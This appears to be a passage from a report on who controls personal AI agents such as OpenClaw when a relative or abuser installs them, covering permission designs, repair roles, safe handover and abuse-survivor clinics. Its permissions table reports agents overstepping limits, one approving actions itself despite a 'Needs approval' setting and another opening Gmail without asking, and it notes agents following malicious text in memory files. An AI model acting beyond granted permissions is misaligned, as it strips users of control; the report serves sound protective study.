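A service could ask whether the person signing in is setting up the agent for someone else. An honest nephew would say yes and could then get a role of his own, but a dishonest one would say no. The service might do better to let the first token run for only a week, then have Maria renew it from her own phone after her nephew has gone home. She would see the list of permissions without anyone hurrying her. This would help Elena less, because her husband lives with her.

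### How current agents ask for permission

Agents could also limit the nephew's power by asking Maria before they act. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined how five commercial products did this in late May and early June 2026.

| Agent | How it handled permission | What the user couldn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Asked the user by default | With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft |
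| Claude Cowork, for desktop tasks | Relied on asking the user | The app had no way to withdraw access to a folder, and old sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | Asked about every action that needed permission | The user couldn't approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT in agent mode | Had no permissions to set for its remote browser | It opened Gmail freely, which needed permission in chat mode |
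| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Asked by default, with an optional AI reviewer | The reviewer covered all the tools in a session or none |

People who get too many permission requests tend to ignore warnings or allow too much. The usual alternative in these products was to let an AI reviewer decide, sometimes without telling the user. Michael and Roesner conclude that asking by default can create the appearance of control while users lose some actual control. They could judge these closed products only from the outside, and the products change quickly. Their result for ChatGPT's agent mode is also hard to reconcile with Trend Micro's finding that it typically asks before sending an email. The two teams may have tested different versions or different actions.

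At the pace OpenClaw released updates before version 2.0, Maria would have to approve about 168 a year, and she could not judge any of them. She might mistake a request to let her nephew read her messages for another update.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems, nearly all from research papers, that let users set an agent's permissions. Only six clearly let users change or cancel a permission later. Most of the designs guard against an agent that makes mistakes or follows malicious text. Only one deals with a malicious user among several, which is closer to Maria's problem.

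### OpenClaw's named roles

OpenClaw already lets an administrator give each person a named role. The gateway identifies people by a verified login, and the role sets which agents they may run, the most they may do on the gateway, and whether their new sessions must run in a sandbox. The role also controls how much access they have to other people's conversations, from none to taking part. A role can only reduce the permissions someone already has. If an administrator moves a person to another role, the gateway closes that person's connections immediately.

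No role seems to let the nephew update the gateway without also giving him access to Maria's messages. According to OpenClaw, updates require administrative permission, and an administrator keeps access to everyone's sessions. A lesser role could hide her conversations from him, but it wouldn't let him install updates. If that role included the general write permission, he could still use the gateway's tools, possibly including the one that reads her email. Roles also don't restrict anyone who connects with the shared token.

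OpenClaw calls these roles "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". They aren't meant to stop a person who wants to get round them.

OpenClaw already has a feature close to what Maria needs. A person using its control page with limited access can request administrative access, and someone who already has that authority must approve the request. In principle, Maria could be the one to approve it. But her approval would give her nephew full administrative access, and that access would stay in his device's pairing record after the repair.

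### A repair role for Maria's nephew

A better design must first end the nephew's control of the server. Maria could become the customer of a hosting company that runs the gateway for her, with nobody in her family having the server login. She would still have to trust the company, which could read her messages.

Maria connects her Google account herself. The company keeps the tokens in a vault of the kind that *AI Identity* describes, which gives the agent a reference to each token and never the token itself. Anyone repairing the agent then has no token to copy. Her nephew gets a login in his own name, with these rules:

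| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| See whether the agent is running, its version and any error codes | He can do this at any time |
| Restart or pause the agent | He can do this at any time, and Maria gets a notice |
| Install an official update or return to the previous version | He can do this at any time |
| Read a log that may contain messages | Maria must approve, for one day's log and for one hour |
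| Change instructions, scheduled jobs or permitted senders | Maria must approve each change, described in plain words |
| Read or copy all her conversations | The company never allows it, even if she approves |
| Change the phone number for approvals | Only Maria can do this, after a week's delay and a letter to her home |

The word "official" matters in the third rule because, if the nephew could choose the code, he could install a version that forwarded her email to him. The company should accept only releases signed by the software's maintainers, and refuse to go back to a version with a known security fault. It should also treat add-ons as changes to the instructions, since many of them are.

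Suppose an update breaks the gateway. The company texts the nephew, who tries a restart and then restores the previous version. Maria's agent answers her again by lunchtime, and the nephew has seen only a version number and an error code.

A month later, the agent moves Maria's dental appointment to the wrong day. Error codes won't show why, so somebody has to read what the agent read. The nephew asks for an hour's access to that day's log. The company calls Maria on her landline, using the number she gave them herself before he had any role. A recorded voice tells her who is asking, which day's messages he would see and when his access would end, and she presses a key to allow or refuse it. She could also refuse and show him the conversation on her own phone when he next visits.

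His role runs for a year, and then Maria renews it or lets it lapse. If she forgets, he should lose the ability to request more access but keep the restart and update buttons, so that one missed letter doesn't leave her without a working agent.

This would settle much of the dispute over repairs, since most repairs can be done without reading any messages. It would help less with carers who want to check the agent's judgement, because they need to see some of what it saw. The nephew would also keep a little power over Maria, since he could pause her agent after an argument, though she would know he had done it.

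The more serious weakness is that the nephew chooses the product. An installer who wants to read Maria's email will rent his own server and tell her it's cheaper. The design would protect her only if companies made it the normal way to set up an agent for someone else, or if a person other than the installer picked the company.

### If someone puts pressure on Maria

The nephew might ring Maria beforehand and say, "Press one when they call, or I can't fix it." The company would then receive a valid approval, and checking her identity wouldn't reveal the pressure, because Maria herself would be pressing the key.

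The design can still limit what he gains by it. One approval gives him one day's log for an hour, and the company won't release all of Maria's conversations, so nobody can press her into sharing them. But if she approved a request every Sunday, he would soon have the equivalent of the weekly report again. The company could cap the number of requests and tell her how many he has made that month.

Maria could also name a friend from the choir who would receive notices of these requests but have no access. Some US banks similarly let customers name a trusted contact, whom the bank can ring if something looks wrong. Changes to the agent's instructions could wait a day so that the friend has time to ask Maria about them. Some participants in Havens' study worried about emergencies, and the delay could be a problem in one, but a nephew who can restart or pause the agent without approval can deal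 with most emergencies while he waits.

The approval step gives Elena almost no protection. Her husband may be in the room when the phone rings, and he can take it from her or stand there until she agrees. If she refuses, he will know. The company could report a refusal and an unanswered call in the same words, so she could say she had missed the call. Notifying a friend could help her or put her in more danger, depending on whether the friend calls her husband to complain. Most of her protection would come from the rule that no approval releases all her conversations.

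That rule has a drawback. Maria may sincerely want her nephew to see everything, and as a competent adult she is entitled to show him. She could still hand him her phone, but the company would refuse to give him the same access remotely. Some families will find this paternalistic, with some justification.

### If Maria can no longer decide

If Maria has dementia in five years, she might approve every request without understanding it, and the phone call wouldn't protect her. Or she might stop answering, and then her nephew couldn't correct an instruction that no longer suited her.

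She can prepare for this while she still has capacity by naming someone, such as her daughter, to approve requests in her place, and by making a lasting power of attorney to give the choice legal force. That person should not be the nephew, because he would then be approving his own requests. A quarter of LINK's helpers said another trusted person also helped. One of them, Elaine, holds power of attorney jointly with the cousin of the friend she helps, and she values the clarity and transparency of working together.

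The company should need more than the nephew's word before it starts ringing the daughter, because his own access is in question. An independent assessment would be better evidence, and it should cover particular decisions, as the law on capacity does. Maria may be unable to judge a request about an error log and still be clear that she doesn't want her nephew reading letters from the choir. The daughter would need a login in her own name. Otherwise she may use her mother's, as many of the attorneys in LINK's survey did.

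Often there is no daughter. If the nephew is the only person helping, he may become both the repairer and the attorney, so the two jobs are no longer separate. He would still have a legal duty to act in Maria's best interests. The company could also send a yearly record of his access to a solicitor or a local charity, if someone paid them to read it.

If Maria never made a power of attorney, her family might have to ask the Court of Protection, which handles such cases in England and Wales, to appoint a deputy to make decisions for her. In the meantime, her nephew could keep the agent running but couldn't open her messages or change its instructions. That is probably tolerable for a few months if the agent only reminds her about dentist appointments. If it also pays her bills, pausing it may be safer, but somebody will then have to pay the bills by hand.

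## Whether control can be taken back safely

A limited repair role works only if somebody arranges it in advance, and Maria's nephew set up her agent without one. If she now wants him to stop looking after the agent but can't take it back without his agreement, she was in charge of it only as long as he cooperated.

The closest evidence on how to take it back comes from the technology clinics that work with survivors of partner abuse.

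### How a technology clinic works

*Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (Havron, Freed and colleagues, 2019) describes a service of this kind, designed with New York City's office for combating domestic violence. The researchers took their plans to 56 professionals in 14 focus groups, including social workers, lawyers and police officers, who edited the questionnaires and other materials. After nine rounds of changes, several groups in a row had nothing to add.

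A survivor comes to the clinic through a professional who knows her history. She and a trained technologist then go through three stages, called understand, investigate and advise.

The consultant begins by asking the client what worries her most. The consultant also uses a questionnaire as a reminder of subjects the client may not bring up, such as whether the abuser could guess her passwords. At the professionals' suggestion, the researchers added five questions about children's devices, which may travel between two homes. The consultant also draws a map, called a technograph, of the people, devices and accounts in the client's life. It can reveal indirect routes, such as a child's tablet that lets someone get past the security codes on the mother's account.

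Next, the consultant and the survivor check her account security pages together, using written guides. They also connect her phone by cable to a laptop running ISDi, a scanning tool the researchers built. ISDi compares the phone's apps with lists of known spyware and dual-use apps, and looks for signs that someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions. It installs nothing on the phone, because some spyware reports new apps to the abuser. When the researchers tried it on phones with six powerful spyware apps, five gave the abuser no sign of the scan, and the sixth could reveal only that someone had plugged in a USB cable.

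Finally, the consultant explains what they found and what she could change. She decides what to do, usually after discussing the consequences with the professional, and may go home without changing any settings.

### What the consultations found

Over six months, the researchers saw 44 survivors, who brought 105 devices. They found problems for 23 of the survivors (52%). Fourteen had passwords that the abuser knew or could probably guess, and 12 had accounts connected to the abuser's devices or to unfamiliar ones. Four shared a phone plan with the abuser or had one that he paid for, and three had possible spyware. Some had more than one of these problems.

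The scan revealed less than the questions and the account pages did. It flagged 79 apps, but 18 were false alarms, and the survivors recognised all but one of the other 61. Havron and colleagues suggest that an abuser who can log in has little need for spyware. Most of the survivors had also changed or reset their phones since leaving.

In most cases the researchers couldn't prove that an abuser had used the weakness they found, and they didn't measure whether unwanted access fell afterwards. The study is therefore good evidence that a clinic can find ways an abuser could get access, but weaker evidence that survivors regained control.

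Freed, Havron and colleagues (2019), in *Is my phone hacked?*, analysed consultations with 31 survivors from the same field study, so the two totals overlap. They found problems for 14 of the 31, and their account helps explain why survivors' own efforts had failed. More than once, a survivor had chosen strong passwords and changed them often, but the abuser still seemed to get in. She had saved the passwords in notes or photos, which her phone copied to a cloud account that he could probably open. Maria could make the same mistake by asking her agent to remember her new password.

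Other survivors had locked themselves out. One had changed her phone number and then couldn't reset her passwords, because the services still relied on the old number. Another survivor kept an account that her abuser could open, because giving it up would have meant losing hundreds of dollars' worth of music. Maria might be similarly reluctant to give up an agent that has spent a year learning her habits.

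### What carries over to an agent

The clinic's method would help Maria, but parts of it need work. The right-hand column is an inference from how OpenClaw is built.

| Part of the consultation | What would still work | What a consultant would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Questions about passwords, phone plans and who bought each device | Who pays for the server, who wrote the instructions and who receives the agent's reports |
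| Technograph | The map of people, devices and accounts | The gateway, its tokens, its scheduled jobs and the backups |
| Account checks | Google's list, which shows that the agent has access | A way to find out who can read the agent's server |
| Scan | A search for monitoring apps on Maria's phone | A tool that looks for paired devices, permitted senders and scheduled jobs on a gateway |
| Advice | Planning for how the other person may react | Instructions for replacing a server |

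Someone could probably write a scanner for gateways, since OpenClaw can already list paired devices. But Maria can't bring a rented server to the clinic the way a survivor can bring her phone, so the consultant would still depend on Maria's nephew for a login.

### A handover for Maria

Suppose the nephew is moving abroad. Maria isn't afraid of him, but she no longer wants him to have access to her messages, and a friend from the choir has offered to help. The order of the steps matters, because if Maria creates new keys while he still has access, he may be able to read them.

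1. Maria starts on a device that her nephew has never set up or used. Otherwise he might be able to see her new passwords as she saves them. Library computers and cheap temporary phones are among the safe devices suggested by Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, a study of chatbots' advice to survivors. She writes the new passwords on paper.
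2. She secures her Google account, starting with the recovery email and phone number, because her nephew could use his own number to undo a new password. She adds her number and checks that it works before she removes his. Then she changes the password and removes any passkeys and logins that aren't hers. The new password also cuts off the agent's access to her mail, so the server doesn't receive the reset links for her other accounts, which she secures next.
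3. She opens a hosting account in her own name. Her nephew could transfer the old server to her, but he may have forgotten a login that he left on it. If the agent uses a Telegram bot, he transfers the bot or she creates a new one.
4. She withdraws the old agent's remaining access at Google and every other service, and ends its WhatsApp session. Her nephew stops the old gateway and cancels the key to the AI model. Had she done this before she had a server of her own, she would have had to reconnect her accounts on his, where he could copy the new tokens.
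5. Her friend installs a current, official copy of the program on the new server. Maria signs in to each account herself and pairs only her own devices.
6. She restores only those instructions and memories that she and her friend have read.
7. A month later, they check the recovery details, the connected apps and the scheduled jobs again.

Copying the old agent to a new machine would be quicker, but it would bring back much of what Maria is trying to leave behind. OpenClaw's instructions for such a move are to copy two folders, which include the agent's keys and conversations.

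Leaving out the keys doesn't solve the problem either. Hermes, another agent, has a tool for importing an OpenClaw set-up. According to Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw*, the tool leaves out API keys unless the user asks for them, but it copies the persona file directly and can also copy the operating instructions in AGENTS.md. If those instructions tell the agent to copy the nephew in on hospital letters, the new agent may do so from its first day.

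The usual advice for restoring a phone is also misleading for an agent. Prakash and colleagues explain that after spyware it is generally safe to restore photos, contacts and messages, but that restoring apps may reinstall the spyware. An agent follows text, so restoring its memory file can be as risky as restoring an app. Maria and her friend should start with blank files and copy in the lines they want. They should be wary of links to web pages that somebody else can edit, and of any note about what Maria has agreed to.

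If her nephew refused to help, Maria could still do most of this, because she would be replacing his server instead of taking it over. She can therefore regain control over what an agent does for her from now on, provided she can still get into her Google account. Havron and colleagues describe a composite case in which an ex-husband changed the recovery details on a woman's Gmail account and locked her out of it, along with all her business contacts. If that happened to Maria, she would first have to persuade Google that the account was hers.

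Maria can't restore the privacy of conversations her nephew has already copied. She can ask him to delete them, but she can't check whether he did. The friend is now an installer too, with much the same access her nephew had, unless Maria picks a hosting company that runs the gateway for her.

### Deleting, repairing or rebuilding

Deleting the app, even from the server, doesn't lock the nephew out, because his recovery number and any tokens he has copied still work. Datawhale's *OpenClaw AI Agent Security Risks and Comprehensive Protection Guide* recommends changing credentials as well as uninstalling the agent completely. Deletion can also destroy the only record of where the agent was sending its reports.

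Rebuilding takes hours and isn't always necessary. Suppose a technician installed the agent on Maria's own laptop and openly left himself a remote connection. She controls the machine and has no reason to think he hid another connection, so instead of rebuilding, her friend can remove his access, read the instructions and the list of jobs, and replace the keys.

OpenClaw's procedure for a suspected break-in covers much of this repair. The owner stops the gateway, closes it to outside connections and blocks risky message channels. Then they replace the gateway token, the copies of it on other computers and the keys to outside services. OpenClaw also has a command that clears all paired devices.

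The friend should also update the program. OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026) describes another fault that kept old connections open, this time after someone replaced a device's token. Version 2026.3.31 fixed it. The update matters because the installer may well be connected when Maria removes him.

If the installer had full control of the machine and Maria has reason to distrust him, she should rebuild it, because her friend could read every file and still miss an altered program. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT Agent, the customer has no server to rebuild, so securing the account and checking its connected apps, saved instructions and scheduled tasks should usually be enough.

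### When removal is dangerous

Elena shouldn't follow Maria's list without planning for how her husband might react. OpenClaw's procedure begins by stopping the gateway, which is sensible when the intruder is a stranger, but Elena's husband owns the computer the gateway runs on and would probably notice the same day. An abuser who suddenly loses access may turn to physical violence to regain control.

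Professionals who work with survivors therefore make a safety plan before anyone changes a setting. One paralegal told Havron and colleagues that in some cases "it would be advantageous to leave the spyware on", while in others it should be removed immediately. In the consultations that Freed and colleagues analysed, safety planning usually covered what the abuser would notice, what information he would lose and how he was likely to react.

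If Elena withdrew the agent's access to her email, it would stop answering recruiters, and her husband might ask why. He would also no longer see her interviews or any messages about leaving. Only Elena can judge how he would react, ideally with help from an adviser who has seen similar cases. She might decide to let the agent keep handling recruiters for now and contact a lawyer from a new email account on a device he doesn't know about. But he would still be reading everything she leaves in the old account.

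She may also need evidence. Havron and colleagues' consultants discuss evidence with survivors before anyone deletes an app, and suggest photographing whatever they find. At the time, a photo or screenshot was the normal standard of evidence in New York's family courts. Elena could photograph Google's list of connected apps, her husband's number in the recovery settings and any report the agent has sent him. OpenClaw recommends collecting times, conversations and a short extract from the log, but those records are on his computer, and opening them could alert him.

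Elena should also take her pictures with a device that doesn't share an account with him. One survivor took a screenshot of a suspicious login on a phone that was about to copy it to an account her abuser could open. The consultants had her delete it, including from the recently deleted folder. Even a printed guide from a clinic can be risky if Elena takes it home.

Some survivors decide not to wait. One told her consultant that she wanted to change everything at once and would call the police if her abuser reacted, and the consultants respected her decision. The consultants also had survivors make the changes themselves, partly to teach them how.

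The city's office hadn't told Havron and colleagues of any retaliation linked to these consultations. But all except one of the survivors had already left their abusers, so this is limited reassurance for Elena, who still lives with her husband.

### Advice from chatbots and the web

Elena may not be able to visit a clinic without explaining where she has been, so she might ask a chatbot. Prakash and colleagues gathered survivors' questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and posed them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots made for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. They prompted the two general models to put the survivor's safety first.

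Experts rated 268 answers, 139 from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the others. They found 86% inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. The share they considered unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee, so a chatbot built for survivors wasn't necessarily safer. Often the fault was an omission, including 88 failures to warn against tipping off the abuser and 80 failures to warn that changes could lead to escalation. In other cases the advice didn't fit the problem, such as changing passwords in response to harassment on social media.

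The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate answers from the four chatbots. Most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between answers that the experts considered perfect and the rest. The comparison is weak because only 22 answers were perfect, but it provides no evidence that people can spot the unsafe ones. Many participants did worry about retaliation, including one whose spouse paid the phone bill and would want to know why she needed her own plan.

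In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with other sources of help. They drew 2,797 questions from a decade of posts in a Reddit forum about stalking. For 50 of these, they checked the advice for anything that could increase the danger or destroy evidence, such as resetting a phone without considering the consequences.

| Source of advice | What the researchers checked | Share with damaging advice |
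|---|---|---|
| Google results | 236 relevant web pages | 17.3% |
| Reddit | 30 relevant discussions | 13.3% |
| Five chatbots | 250 answers | 19.6% |

The Reddit figure represents just four discussions, and the two people who coded the web pages often disagreed before settling on a label. The numbers therefore can't establish which source is safest, but they do show that the problem isn't limited to chatbots. One web page advised deleting a harasser's voicemails. Claude, GPT and Ruth suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without mentioning the risk of renewed contact.

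Newer models have replaced most of those in the two studies. Tabassum and colleagues collected answers in September 2025 from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and HopeChat. Neither study tested advice about removing an AI agent. Even a better model would have to find out whether the person asking is more like Maria or Elena, which it can't tell from a question such as "How do I remove OpenClaw?"

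Tabassum and colleagues recommend giving advice in stages, with reversible steps first. A chatbot might suggest that Elena photograph the list of connected apps before it mentions removing any. The same principle would help Maria, who could have the old server switched off for a month before anyone erases it, in case she has forgotten to save something.

### Who could carry it out

Maria can do more of the work than she might expect, including signing in, withdrawing permissions and deciding what the new agent should remember. She probably can't build a server, and she may not notice a means of access she has never heard of.

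Clinics are best at finding those ways in and planning for danger, but there are very few of them. *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions* (Ramjit, Dolci and colleagues, 2024) covers three in the United States, with 25 consultants in New York and four each in Seattle and Madison. Prakash and colleagues knew of no others in the country, though Tabassum and colleagues mention one more, Mavs ETA. These clinics serve people who have experienced abuse, so Maria wouldn't qualify just because she wants a different helper.

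Helping survivors is also hard to do well. Ramjit and colleagues describe a composite survivor who believes that her ex-partner hacks every new phone as soon as she buys it. Account checks don't reassure her, and the session runs over time. A consultant who agrees with her to comfort her could strengthen a mistaken fear. With an AI agent, a consultant could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real threat, because "he can read everything I tell it" may sound like panic even when it is true.

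All 31 survivors in Freed and colleagues' study handed over and unlocked their devices without hesitation. They trusted the consultants because they trusted the centre that had referred them. Havron and colleagues want clinics to screen volunteers carefully because an abuser might apply.

People may trust a paid remover just as quickly, with much less reason. He has the same access as the original installer, and Maria can't tell whether he leaves a way in for himself. Havron and colleagues add that commercial technicians often fail to diagnose this kind of abuse, and can put a survivor in more danger by making changes without a safety plan. Maria could reduce the risk by hiring him only to prepare an empty server, then connecting her accounts after he had finished and her friend had removed his login. She would still be trusting the software he installed.

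The services could make recovery much easier. Freed and colleagues suggest that people should be able to tell a company about a break-up or divorce, much as they report a lost bank card, and get specific steps for separating their accounts. People could report a change of helper in the same way. Google could show Maria every login, token, passkey and recovery number on one page and let her cancel any she didn't want. Like any page that makes security settings easier to change, it would need a safeguard to stop Elena's husband from misusing it.

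The hosting company would find it harder to help. It can switch off the old server and erase the disk, but its records correctly list Maria's nephew as the customer.
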